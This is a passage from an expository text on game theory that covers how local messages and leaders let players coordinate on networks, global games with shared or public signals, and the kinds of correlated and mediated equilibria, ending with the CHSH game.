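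For general r, the communities on the line have 2r + 1 members and the inefficiency is 1/(2r + 1). On a square grid with even r, players can use square communities with r + 1 players on each side, since each corner is then exactly r links from the centre. Each square has (r + 1)² players and accounts for 2(r + 1)² links, of which 2(r + 1) cross a border, so the inefficiency is 1/(r + 1). With r = 50 that is 1/51, compared with 1/101 on the line. Larger communities can be less efficient. With r = 2, the squares have 9 players and an inefficiency of 1/3. A leader can reach 12 other players, which gives a diamond of 13, but dividing the grid into these diamonds gives an inefficiency of 5/13, because a diamond has a longer border for its size than a square.

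Correlation falls with distance in a simple way. Two players in the same community always match, and two players in different communities are independent. On the line, the average correlation between players k links apart is therefore the share of such pairs that fall in one community, which is 1 − k/(2r + 1) until it reaches zero. The table compares this, for r = 2, with a Markov network whose neighbours have the same correlation of 0.8:

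| Links apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader equilibrium, r = 2** | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Markov network** | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

The Markov network's correlation never quite vanishes, so players whose messages travel only two links cannot produce it.

On a ring much longer than r, whose length is a multiple of 2r + 1, Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that players can do no better than with leaders. Two players 2r + 1 links apart act independently, so they mismatch half the time. When they do, at least one link between them must have a mismatch, so the mismatch probabilities on those links add up to at least 1/2. Averaging over every such stretch of the ring shows that, on average, at least 1/(4r + 2) of the links have a mismatch, which is an inefficiency of at least 1/(2r + 1). The argument uses only independence at a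 distance and action symmetry, so it covers every r-local correlated equilibrium and every equilibrium with messages.

### Which networks can be divided cheaply

Leaders do well on the line and the grid because these networks can be split into small communities without cutting many links. Hutchcroft and colleagues call a finite network (ε, r)-amenable if it can be split into pieces of radius at most r by removing at most a share ε of its links. A piece has radius at most r if some member is within r links of all the others. The long ring is (1/(2r + 1), r)-amenable. An infinite network is amenable if it contains finite groups with arbitrarily few border links per member.

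They prove that any (ε, r)-amenable network has a leader equilibrium with inefficiency at most ε and, conversely, that any network with a leader equilibrium of inefficiency ε is (ε, r)-amenable.

Many networks qualify for a small ε once r is large enough. By a theorem of Lipton and Tarjan from the 1970s, they include every network that can be drawn on paper without crossing links, as long as the number of neighbours has a fixed limit. A street map without bridges or tunnels is an example.

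The infinite binary tree is not amenable. Its top ten levels hold 1,023 players, and 512 of them are on the tenth level, where each has two links leading out of the group. In a deeper group, about half the players are still on the bottom level. A similar problem arises in a finite network where every player has three neighbours and there are no short loops, so each player's surroundings look like a tree. A community of m players that contains no loops has at most m − 1 links inside it. These links account for at most 2(m − 1) of the members' 3m link ends, so at least m + 2 links cross the border. Each border link is shared by two communities, so there is more than half a border link per player, out of 1.5 links per player in total. Any division into communities of radius r thus cuts more than a third of the links. Raising r doesn't help unless the communities grow large enough to contain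 loops.

A finite binary tree behaves differently because its branches end. With r = 2, one can cut it into blocks of three levels, starting from the bottom. Each block has seven players and a single link to the block above, so this cuts only about one link in seven, a smaller share than on the line. Leaders fail instead on networks whose branches keep spreading and eventually join up in long loops.

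A sparse random network is the standard example. Each pair of n players is linked independently at random, so that the average player has d neighbours, where d is fixed and greater than 1. As n grows, the network within any fixed distance of almost every player contains no loops. Hutchcroft and colleagues note that for each such d there is some ε > 0 such that, for every r, the probability that the network is (ε, r)-amenable tends to zero.

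### Leaders without private messages or a map

The leader equilibrium relies on private messages and on an agreed division into communities. Hutchcroft and colleagues examine what happens without each of them.

Private messages matter when a player has more neighbours in another community than in their own. If that player could hear the other community's leader, they would follow that leader instead. To avoid this, Hutchcroft and colleagues use stable communities, in which every member has at least as many neighbours inside as outside. They start from any division into communities and expel members who break this rule, one at a time. Each expulsion removes more border links than it creates, so the process must stop. An expelled player can still serve as the leader of the old community. The remaining members follow their leader's public message. Expelled players might hear several leaders,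 but Nash's theorem on symmetric equilibria guarantees that suitable strategies exist for them. The resulting equilibrium's inefficiency is at most ε times the largest number of neighbours any player has. On the line and the grid, the communities are already stable, so public messages do as well as private ones.

Players must also agree on how to divide the network into communities. For networks that look the same from every player's position, such as a ring or a grid whose opposite edges are joined, Hutchcroft and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule and nobody has an assigned role. On the grid, the rule selects each possible square of a given size, including overlapping ones, with a small probability. The borders of the selected squares divide the network, and players in no selected square are on their own.

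Nobody wants to live on a border, so players might try to influence the selection. Hutchcroft and colleagues prevent this with secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. Every member of a square announces a random number between 0 and 1, and the square is selected if the fractional part of the sum falls below a threshold. Whatever number one member picks, the fractional part is still evenly spread between 0 and 1, so no single member can change the odds. In each resulting community, the member who announced the highest number in a separate draw becomes the leader.

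This equilibrium needs messages that travel 4r links, and its inefficiency is at most ε(1 + ln(1/ε)). On a long ring with r = 50, ε is 1/101 and the bound is about 0.056. With an agreed map and the same range of 200 links, leaders would achieve an inefficiency of 1/401, or about 0.0025. Inefficiency may therefore be much higher without the map, although 0.056 is only an upper limit.

### Why no other rule escapes

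Instead of following a leader, players could, for example, use local messages to take a vote or weigh nearby reports more heavily than distant ones. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that if players achieve inefficiency ε by any action-symmetric strategies with range r, the network is (√(8ε), r)-amenable. These alternatives therefore don't help on a network that is hard to divide. The result holds even if the strategies are not an equilibrium, so incentives are not the obstacle.

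The proof turns any rule into a choice of leaders, as majority voting on a long line illustrates. Suppose r = 1 and each player tosses a coin, tells both neighbours the result, and plays the majority of the three coins they know. Two neighbours share two of their three coins. Half the time the shared coins agree, and both players follow them. Otherwise each player follows their own third coin, and the two players match half the time. Neighbours therefore mismatch with probability 1/4, which gives an inefficiency of 1/2. Using leaders would reduce it to 1/3.

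The first step measures how much each coin influences a player's action. Write the coins as +1 or −1 and call them a, b and c. Their majority is

½(a + b + c − abc).

The four terms are uncorrelated with one another, and each accounts for a quarter of the variance of the action. If we divide each term's quarter equally among the coins that appear in it, coin a gets 1/4 from its own term and 1/12 from the product, for a total of 1/3, and the other coins get the same. One can expand any rule in this way. The resulting weights are the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing credit among contributors, and Hutchcroft and colleagues call them the Shapley influence distribution. They add up to one and fall only on players within r links.

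The distance between two players' influence distributions is the share of weight that one would have to move to turn one into the other. In the example, neighbours differ in one coin out of three, so the distance between their distributions is 1/3. Hutchcroft and colleagues prove that if two players mismatch with probability p, this distance is at most 2√p. They call this a contraction property. It means that players who rarely mismatch must draw on nearly the same sources in nearly the same proportions. This holds because the coefficients of a rule's terms form a vector of length one, and the mismatch probability fixes the distance between two players' vectors. The influence weights come from the squares of the coefficients, so they cannot differ much when the vectors are close. Taking squares also produces the square root in the bound.

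In the last step, players choose their leaders. Every source draws one random number from an exponential distribution. Each player divides each number by the weight they give that source and follows the source with the smallest result, so a source with twice the weight is twice as likely to become the player's leader. Because all players use the same draws, two neighbours choose different leaders with probability at most twice the distance between their distributions over sources. In the majority example the weights are equal, so each player follows the source with the smallest of three numbers. Two neighbours have four sources between them and share two. They agree when the smallest of the four numbers belongs to a shared source, which happens half the time.

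Every follower is within r links of their leader, so cutting the links between players with different leaders leaves pieces that meet the definition of amenability. On average this cuts at most a share √(8ε) of the links, so at least one outcome of the draws cuts no more than that share.

On the tree-like network where each node has three neighbours, every division cuts more than a third of the links. So √(8ε) must exceed 1/3, and no local strategies can bring the inefficiency ε below 1/72.

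The argument does not depend on payoffs, and Hutchcroft and colleagues state it for any numbers with mean zero and variance one, each determined by independent randomness within r links. It therefore also limits games in which players have independent private tastes, and repeated games in which players see only their neighbours' moves, since an action in round t can depend only on people within t links. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) uses similar local messages for a different problem, in which players want to coordinate only if an uncertain state is favourable.

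### Correlation at a distance on a branching network

On the line, a larger r lets correlation reach as far as one likes. Backhausz, Szegedy and Virág (2013), in *Ramanujan graphings and correlation decay in local algorithms*, prove that this fails on networks where every player has d neighbours and there are no short loops. If all players apply the same local rule to independent random inputs, the correlation between two players k links apart is at most

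(k + 1 − 2k/d) × (d − 1)^(−k/2).

The range r doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only for the requirement that the network have no loop shorter than k + 2r + 2. With three neighbours each, the ceiling is as follows:

| Links apart | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest possible correlation** | 0.943 | 0.833 | 0.471 | 0.135 | 0.007 |

On a long line with r = 1,000, players 20 links apart have an average correlation of 0.99 in a leader equilibrium. This is consistent with the formula, which equals 1 at every distance when d = 2.

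A rough count explains the decay. If N independent actions each have correlation ρ with yours, then Nρ² can't exceed 1, because together they can't explain more than all of the variance in your action. On a network where each player has three neighbours, the number of players k links away doubles with each extra link, so if their actions were independent of one another, ρ would have to shrink by a factor of √2 per link. Their actions are not quite independent, so the formula has an extra factor in front. The proof uses the spectrum of the network, and Backhausz and colleagues show that the bound is essentially the best possible when outputs can be any number. For neighbours, the bound implies an inefficiency of at least 0.057, above the 1/72 (about 0.014) from the general theorem, but only when everyone follows the same rule.

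### How much better than leaders can players do?

Hutchcroft and colleagues proved that if the best leader equilibrium on a network has inefficiency e, no strategies can achieve an inefficiency below e²/8. For e = 0.01 the bound is 0.0000125, so the theorem does not rule out strategies with 1/800 of the best leader equilibrium's inefficiency. Hutchcroft and colleagues asked whether leader equilibria are always optimal, as they are on rings.

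Peretz and Kraizberg (2026), in *Entropy Bounds for Local Coordination and Graph Amenability*, closed most of the gap and showed that the answer is no. To get their better bound, they put all the random sources in a fixed order, reveal them one at a time, and measure each source's influence by the number of bits it adds to what is known about a player's action. A choice that is equally likely to be A or B carries exactly one bit, so the influences on it add up to one. If the action is the majority of three coin flips, the first coin's influence is 0.19, the second's is 0.31 and the third's is 0.5. The influences depend on the order, but the argument still works because the order is the same for every player.

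If two players mismatch with probability p, the distance between their credits is at most the binary entropy of p,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 this is 0.08, compared with 0.2 from the earlier method, and the advantage grows as p shrinks. The rest of the proof picks leaders as before. If the best inefficiency with any two-action strategies is x, then leaders can achieve an inefficiency of at most 2h(x/2), which is roughly x log(1/x) for small x. When leaders achieve 0.01, the lower bound for everyone else rises from 0.0000125 to about 0.0008. On the tree-like network with three neighbours each, it rises from 0.014 to about 0.049.

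Peretz and Kraizberg also construct networks on which voting beats every choice of leaders. A few hub players, k in total, toss coins, and each of the many ordinary players follows a weighted majority of the coins they can see. Linked players have such similar weights that their votes differ for only two of the 2ᵏ possible results, which are mirror images of each other. With 20 hubs, two linked ordinary players mismatch about once in 524,000 games. Any assignment of leaders does worse by a factor that grows like √k. To prove this, Peretz and Kraizberg gradually raise one hub's weight from zero. Players who give a hub no weight cannot see its coin and so cannot follow it, and they show that this forces some neighbours along the way to have different leaders. The voting rule can also be an action-symmetric Nash equilibrium, so taking incentives into account does not restore the advantage of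 following leaders.

Leaders can therefore fall short of the optimum by more than any constant factor. The worst-case factor lies somewhere between the square root of the logarithm and the logarithm itself. On a finite tree, however, the inefficiency of the best leaders is at most four times the optimum. If both r and the number of neighbours are bounded, the ratio of inefficiency to the optimum is bounded too. But the constant in the proof is about 28 billion for r = 2 and three neighbours, so the entropy bound is more useful in practice.

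These results depend on players having only two actions. If players could choose any number and wanted to be close to their neighbours, averaging would be more efficient than following leaders. On a long ring with r = 10, if each player takes a weighted sum of the coins within reach, with weights that fall steadily with distance, and rescales it to have variance one, the inefficiency is 1/81, compared with 1/21 for leaders. The square root in the original theorem is correct for such games, up to a constant. If players have to round their sums to A or B, the advantage disappears and the inefficiency is roughly 0.1, because players whose sums are near zero often round in different directions.

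### Local correlation that no local rule produces

Every equilibrium of the message game gives an r-local correlated equilibrium, because players more than 2r links apart have no message source in common. The converse is false. Hutchcroft and colleagues cite work in probability theory on patterns that are independent at a distance although no local procedure generates them.

Holroyd and Liggett (2014), in *Finitely dependent coloring*, construct a random pattern in which each position on an infinite line gets one of four colours, neighbours never share a colour, and any two groups of positions more than one link apart are independent. A stretch of the pattern can be generated by giving each position a random colour, revealing the colours in random order, and starting again if two revealed positions ever have the same colour with no revealed position between them. The positions cannot produce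 such a pattern by all applying one common rule to independent random numbers within some fixed distance, because some neighbours would share a colour, however large the distance and however many colours there are. According to *Finitely Dependent Processes on Subshifts* (2026), Burton, Goulet and Meester found an earlier pattern of this kind in 1993. Holroyd and Liggett regard the older examples as technical constructions made for the purpose.

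The colouring is also a correlated equilibrium of a simple game in which the colours are actions and players want to differ from their neighbours. When everyone follows it, each player gets the highest possible payoff, so nobody has a reason to deviate.

The impossibility proof does not extend to r-local correlated equilibria, because it attributes each player's action to independent sources nearby, and these equilibria may have no such sources. Hutchcroft and colleagues consider this equilibrium concept more appealing than the message game in many ways. They conjecture that similar limits hold for it, but so far they have proved this only for rings.

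## Shared signals about an uncertain state of the world

Players learned nothing about their payoffs from the leaders' coins in the last section, because A and B were equally good. But people often have to coordinate without knowing whether a joint action is worthwhile. A signal is then evidence about both the payoffs and what the other players have seen and will do. If several players' signals reflect the same facts, their actions become correlated even though nobody has set up a device to correlate them.

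### A safe action and a risky one

Economists study such situations with global games, which Carlsson and van Damme introduced in 1993. In a global game, payoffs depend on a state of the world, and each player sees a slightly inaccurate signal of it. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the idea with two players who each decide whether to invest, where the number θ is the state:

| | Second player invests | Second player does not |
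|---|---|---|
| **First player invests** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **First player does not** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Investing is risky, while not investing is safe and always gives a payoff of 0. If both players knew θ, both would invest when it was above 1 and neither would when it was below 0. If θ were between 0 and 1, they would face a coordination game in which "both invest" and "neither invests" are Nash equilibria.

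Suppose instead that each player sees their own signal, which is θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before seeing their signals, the players consider every value of θ equally likely. A strategy now assigns an action to each possible signal. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy picks the best action for every signal, given what that signal implies about θ and the other player's signal. Aumann's correlated equilibria have the same form, except that his random states do not affect payoffs.

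### Beliefs about beliefs

Let σ be 0.1. A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing even if the other invests, so refrains. A player with a signal of 0.1 expects θ to be 0.1, but sees a 24% chance that the other player's signal is below 0. Investing therefore pays at most 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14 on average, so this player refrains too, as does anyone with a signal below about 0.15. Once both players know this, anyone with a signal below about 0.25 refrains, then anyone below 0.31, and so on up to 1/2. The same reasoning works downwards from signals above 1, where players invest whatever the other does. In the only equilibrium, players invest if their signal is above 1/2 and refrain if it is below. A player exactly at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it, so investing pays θ − 1/2 on average.

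The result is the same however small σ is. Suppose σ is 0.006 and both players receive a signal of 0.4. Each is more than 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, and more than 99% sure that the other is more than 99% sure of this. Such statements hold for ten levels and fail at the eleventh. Each player would gain about 0.4 if both invested, but neither does.

Game theorists call beliefs about other people's beliefs higher-order beliefs. Monderer and Samet (1989) called a fact common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. In the investment game, no lower bound on θ, such as "θ is above 0.2", becomes common p-belief for any p above 1/2. Each further level of belief requires a higher signal, so every signal is eventually too low.

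The players' actions are still strongly correlated because θ is their common cause. With σ = 0.1, each player invests 98% of the time when θ is 0.7 and 2% of the time when it is 0.3.

### Adding a public signal

Morris and Shin then let both players know that θ is normally distributed around a public value y with standard deviation τ. Several equilibria can exist if this public information is accurate enough compared with the private signals, or more precisely if

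(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) > 2π.

With τ = 0.1, the left-hand side is 67 when private signals have an error of 0.1, well above 2π ≈ 6.3. When the error is 0.03, it is 4.7, and only one equilibrium remains. The public signal helps the players predict each other because each knows that the other has seen it. When most of what they know is public, they can expect each other to invest or to refrain, and either expectation can be correct.

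Public news can have a large effect even when there is only one equilibrium. With τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.03, the public value makes up only 8% of the weight in a player's estimate of θ. When the public value is 1/2, players invest if their estimate is above 1/2, but when it is 1/3, they invest only if their estimate is above 0.88. A player with a high estimate and bad public news expects the other's private signal to be lower than their own, so they doubt that the other will invest. Morris and Shin suggest that this is why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little news.

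*Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021) reaches a similar result for players who get private information about each other's actions. If this information is precise enough, several equilibria are possible again.

### Signals that some players share

Some signals fall between the private and public cases because some players see them and others do not. Dahleh, Tahbaz-Salehi and colleagues (2016) study these signals in *Coordination with Local Information*, using a game whose applications include the adoption of new technology. Adopting is the risky action, and its payoff is the share of the other players who adopt minus θ, the quality of the old technology. A high θ therefore favours the safe action, which is keeping the old technology. Players adopt when their signal of θ is below some cutoff, and everyone knows who sees which signals.

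Suppose there are three players and the signals are almost exact. If all three see the same signal, any cutoff from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. If each sees a private signal, the only equilibrium cutoff is 1/2. If player 1 sees a private signal while players 2 and 3 share one, the equilibrium cutoffs range from 1/3 to 2/3.

To see where these numbers come from, suppose that everyone's cutoff is close to t. Player 1 is indifferent at the cutoff, and so must think that the other two adopt with probability t. Because the errors are symmetric, players 2 and 3 at their own cutoff think that player 1 adopts with probability 1 − t. If player 2 expects player 3 to adopt, the payoff from adopting is ½(1 + 1 − t) − t, which is at least 0 when t is at most 2/3. If player 2 expects player 3 not to adopt, the payoff is ½(1 − t) − t, which is at most 0 when t is at least 1/3. When t is between 1/3 and 2/3,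 players 2 and 3 each do best by matching the other, so their shared signal can determine whether they both adopt.

Dahleh and colleagues prove a general formula for games in which each player sees exactly one signal. It amounts to a simple count. The lowest possible cutoff is half the share of pairs of players who see different signals, and the highest is one minus the lowest. For 12 players it gives:

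| Who shares a signal | Possible cutoffs |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 0 to 1 |
| Nine players, with three on their own | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| Two groups of six | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| Four groups of three | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Six pairs | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Nobody | 0.5 |

The range shrinks as information becomes more local. In a population of 1,000 divided into groups of ten, it runs only from 0.495 to 0.505. Dahleh and colleagues show that as the population grows, several equilibria remain possible only if some signal keeps reaching a fixed share of people. Signals of limited reach then have almost the same effect as private ones. But players in their model care about what the whole population does, and the pattern of sharing determines only who knows what.

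Players may also see more than one signal. Dahleh and colleagues prove that several equilibria exist if some group of players meets two conditions. No outsider sees any signal that a member sees, and the members can be ordered so that each sees everything the previous one sees. The simplest case is a two-player game in which player 1 sees signal X and player 2 sees both X and Y. Player 2 can predict exactly what player 1 will do, and does best to copy it whenever their own estimate of θ is between 0 and 1. Player 1 knows this, so a range of cutoffs is possible in equilibrium. With σ = 0.1, player 1 can use any cutoff from about 0.09 to 0.91.

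Other ways of sharing can fail to have this effect:

- Three players see signals Y and Z, X and Z, and X and Y, so every pair has a signal in common. No two sets are nested, and there is only one equilibrium if the errors are large enough.
- Player 1 sees X, player 2 sees X and Y, and player 3 sees Y. The sets of players 1 and 2 are nested, but player 3 is an outsider who sees Y. Player 2 can now use Y to predict player 3, and no longer simply copies player 1. Only one equilibrium exists.
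- A fourth player joins this last game and also sees Y. Players 3 and 4 can now predict each other exactly, and several equilibria exist again, although the group conditions still fail. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

These results assume that everyone knows exactly which signals each player sees. Dahleh and colleagues show that almost all of the equilibria remain when players are slightly uncertain about this, provided that at least two players see each signal.

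Players may also garble the observations they share. Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues (2015), in *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing*, prove that players then cannot be in equilibrium if each compares their own estimate of θ with a fixed cutoff. Two players with the same estimate should expect different behaviour from the others if one made a high observation and received low reports, while the other made a low observation and received high reports. If there is enough noise, an equilibrium exists in which players apply a more complicated rule to everything they have observed.

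### When players see every signal nearby

Rospuskova and colleagues study a game in which both payoffs and information depend on a network. The state is high or low with equal probability. The safe action pays 0. The risky action pays a gain if the state is high and all of the player's neighbours also take it, and a loss otherwise. Each player receives a good or bad signal that matches the state with probability p, then sees the signals of everyone within r links. By assumption, players pass these signals on truthfully.

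Let p be 0.7, the gain 1 and the loss 4. If a player thinks the risky action will succeed with probability s, its expected payoff is s − 4(1 − s), which is at least 0 when s is at least 0.8. In general, this threshold, q, is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

Players can easily learn the state. On a line with r = 10, each player sees 21 signals and is at least 80% sure that the state is high if 12 or more are good. When the state is high, a player becomes this sure 93% of the time, and almost always with r = 50. However, players must also be sure enough of their neighbours, who must be sure enough of theirs.

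Rospuskova and colleagues describe the required beliefs level by level. At the first level, a player believes with probability at least q that the state is high. At each later level, the player believes with probability at least q that the state is high and that all their neighbours meet the previous level's condition. A player who meets the condition at every level has network q-belief, which is weaker than common q-belief because each level involves only neighbours instead of the whole population.

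A player has network q-belief if they assign probability at least q to the state being high and all their neighbours also having network q-belief. There is therefore an equilibrium in which players take the risky action exactly when they have network q-belief. In any other equilibrium, players take the risky action only in cases where they would also take it in this one. Coordination on the risky action is therefore possible if and only if players sometimes have network q-belief.

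### Why the line fails

On the line with q = 0.8, no player ever has network q-belief, whatever r is. Even a player who sees only good signals takes the safe action.

Let Ann be any player on the line, and suppose every signal beyond those she can see to her right is bad. With r = 10, the player 21 links to her right sees only bad signals and takes the safe action. That player's neighbour on Ann's side sees all the same signals except the one at the far end. Even if the state is high, that signal is bad with probability 0.3, so the neighbour thinks there is at least a 0.3 chance that the player to their right sees only bad signals and plays safe. The risky action then succeeds with probability at most 0.7, which is below the required 0.8, so the neighbour also plays safe.

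The same step applies to the next player in the chain. Each player sees all but one of the signals that the player on their right sees, and the missing signal has a probability of at least 0.3 of taking whatever value the pattern requires. After 21 steps the argument reaches Ann, whose own signals could be anything. A larger r makes the chain longer but doesn't change the probability at any step. The argument holds even if the bad signals in the pattern don't occur, because it only requires that each player cannot rule out the next player's view.

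Rospuskova and colleagues compare this with Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989, in which two players exchange confirmations that may get lost, so neither is ever sure that the last one arrived. Distance along the line has the same role as the number of messages in Rubinstein's game.

Their general theorem concerns bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a path on which each step brings at most m new signals into view, and which is so long that the players at its two ends see no signal in common. If a network contains a bottleneck and q is above 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, everyone on the network always takes the safe action. With p = 0.7 and a gain of 1, the theorem gives these limits:

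| Network | New signals per step | Only the safe action survives if q is above | Loss above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Two parallel lines, joined like a ladder | 2 | 0.91 | 10.1 |
| Three parallel lines | 3 | 0.973 | 36 |

With a loss of 2 instead of 4, q is 0.67, and the theorem no longer rules out coordination on the line.

A single bottleneck anywhere in the network is enough to make everyone play safe. For example, if an endless line is attached to a grid and q is 0.8, everyone on the grid plays safe, however far they are from the line. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the risky action fails if even one neighbour plays safe. A player next to someone who never takes the risky action will therefore never take it either, so safe play spreads across the whole network.

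### Why the grid succeeds

On a square grid, a player sees 2r² + 2r + 1 signals, and a neighbour sees 2r + 1 that the player does not, or 101 when r = 50. The player cannot predict any one of these signals, but if the state is high, about 70% of them will be good, and this share varies less as r grows.

Rospuskova and colleagues use a rule under which players take the risky action only if the share of good signals is high enough in every "test region" within their view. A test region is an area that some group of players can all see, which on the grid is a slanted rectangle. The rule allows some slack, so very small regions always pass. It is stricter than a simple rule such as "take the risky action if at least 60% of the signals I see are good", which is not enough because most of the good signals might lie in the part of a player's view that a neighbour cannot see. The player would then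 expect that neighbour to see less than 60% good signals.

Suppose a player's signals pass this test. Any region that a neighbour checks has a part the player can see and a part the player can't. The visible part is itself a test region, so it has already passed. The neighbour's region can therefore fail only if the unseen part has unusually few good signals. On the grid, the unseen part of a large region is either empty or contains a number of signals proportional to r, so in the high state the probability that it has too few good signals falls exponentially with r. The number of regions to check is at most (2r + 1)⁴, which grows much more slowly than this probability falls. When r is large enough, players who pass are almost sure that their neighbours pass too, so the rule is self-sustaining.

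This works for any q below 1, and when the state is high, the probability that a given player takes the risky action approaches one as r grows. The proof doesn't show that a realistic r is large enough. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, its estimates guarantee coordination only when r is around 100,000 links, though they are crude and a much smaller r may be enough. There are also networks on which Rospuskova and colleagues prove neither success nor failure.

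### The line and the grid compared

Players coordinate better on the line than on the grid when they choose between equivalent actions. *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz, 2026) showed this for players who follow local leaders. A community on the line has only two border links, and a mismatch there does not spread because the players at the border have no better option.

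In the game with an uncertain state, neighbours on the line also have nearly the same information, but the one signal they don't share is unpredictable. A doubtful player can choose the safe action, and each player who does gives their neighbours a reason to do the same. On the grid, neighbours differ by many more signals, but together these are easier to predict than a single signal.

The failure on the line also depends on players seeing all the raw signals. Suppose the line is divided into communities of 21, and each player reports their signal only to the player in the middle. This leader recommends the risky action to everyone in the community if at least 12 of the 21 signals are good, and the safe action otherwise. When the state is high, each leader recommends the risky action 93% of the time. A player at a border who receives that recommendation is about 99% sure that the state is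 high, even if their own signal was bad. They therefore expect the next community to take the risky action with probability about 0.92, which is above 0.8, so they obey. A player who receives the safe recommendation knows that a neighbour in the same community is playing safe, and does the same.

The recommendation does not show how close the count was, so a player at a border cannot tell when the next community is likely to avoid the risky action. Each signal still influences players up to 20 links away. If everyone could instead see all the signals within 20 links, nobody on the line would ever take the risky action.

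## Private information and the meaning of "without communication"

When players have private information, "without communication" can mean that players send no information or that they receive none, and some devices meet only one of these conditions. A traffic light coordinates drivers without collecting information about them. Each leader on the line, however, collected signals from 21 players and sent back a recommendation, so what one player had seen affected what the others were told.

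### Four kinds of device

Game theorists call a player's private information their type. Let Q(a | t) be the probability that the players take the action profile a when their types are t. Four kinds of equilibrium differ in what the device knows and what a player can learn from it:

| Equilibrium | What the device knows | What its advice can reveal about the other players |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Nothing about the types | Nothing |
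| Belief-invariant | Possibly every type | Nothing |
| Communication | What the players report | Whatever the mediator passes on |
| Bayes correlated | Every type and the state of the world | Anything |

In a correlated equilibrium, the source draws its signals independently of the types, and each player chooses an action based on their own type and signal. A belief-invariant device may use every player's type, but the probability that it gives player i the advice aᵢ depends only on i's own type. In symbols, the sum of Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) over all a₋ᵢ must be the same for every t₋ᵢ. Receiving advice therefore doesn't change a player's beliefs about the other players' types. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) also requires that a player's advice reveal nothing about the state. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) traces the idea to Forges, and to Lehrer, Rosenberg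 and Shmaya. Physicists arrived at it separately and call such correlations non-signalling.

With three or more players, it matters whether they can compare their advice. Suppose player 1's advice is a fair coin toss, and player 2's advice repeats it if player 3's type is 0 and reverses it if player 3's type is 1. Each piece of advice on its own is a fair coin toss, but players 1 and 2 can work out player 3's type by comparing theirs. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2017), in *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information*, rule this out by applying the condition to every group of players.

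In a communication equilibrium, players privately report their types to a mediator, who draws an action profile and privately recommends an action to each player. No player can gain by lying, disobeying, or both. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, explain that the definition is useful because any outcome players reach by talking before a game, with or without a mediator, is also the outcome of some communication equilibrium.

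The Bayes correlated equilibrium of Bergemann and Morris keeps only the obedience conditions, because the mediator already knows everything. Suppose a used car is good with probability 1/2, and the seller knows whether it is. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 2 on a bad one, while the seller gains 1 from any sale. A mediator who has to ask the seller cannot bring about a sale, because the seller will report whatever makes one more likely. A mediator who has inspected the car can recommend buying whenever it is good, and the buyer will obey. The mediator can also recommend buying half of the bad cars, which raises the chance of a sale to 3/4 and reduces the buyer's expected gain to 0.

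*Information design in multi-stage games* proves that Bayes correlated equilibria produce exactly the outcomes that could arise in equilibrium if the players received any further signals. An analyst who doesn't know what the players have learned can therefore use these equilibria to bound what might happen.

### When asking is not enough

Pricing software has made it matter in practice whether a mediator already knows the players' private information or has to ask for it. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, mention a program that combined competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. In their model, firms want to charge more when their rivals do, and each firm privately knows either its costs or the demand for its product.

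If the private information is about costs, a mediator who has to ask firms for it can never change what they do. Low-cost firms gain most when their rivals raise prices, but they want to charge less themselves, and no set of recommendations can both reward honest reports and be worth obeying. If the information is about demand, a mediator can help when the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. When every firm reports low demand, the mediator sometimes tells them so. A firm that reports low demand causes its rivals to charge less than they otherwise would, but it gets useful information in return.

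Dai and Merotto also prove that every type of every firm does at least as well with the mediator as without. But whenever sharing information could raise the firms' total profit, a mediator who has to ask firms for their private information achieves strictly less than one who already knows it.

### A game with two random bits

The differences between shared signals and belief-invariant advice appear in a small game. Two players each receive a random bit, 0 or 1, and choose A or B without seeing the other's bit. They win if their actions match, unless both bits are 1, in which case they win if their actions differ. This is called the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, who published the underlying idea in 1969.

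A player's plan names an action for each bit, so each player has four plans and there are 16 pairs. The table counts how many of the four equally likely pairs of bits each pair of plans wins:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2: always A | Player 2: always B | Player 2: A on 0, B on 1 | Player 2: B on 0, A on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **Always B** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **A on 0, B on 1** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
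| **B on 0, A on 1** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

No pair of strategies wins for all four combinations of bits. To win whenever at least one bit is 0, the players must match in those three cases, which requires each player to take the same action on 0 and on 1. They then also match when both bits are 1, and lose.

A shared signal cannot raise the players' chance of winning above 3/4. Once the signals and any coins the players toss themselves are fixed, each player has a definite plan, and no combination of definite plans wins more than 3/4 of the time. The average over all signals and tosses is therefore also at most 3/4.

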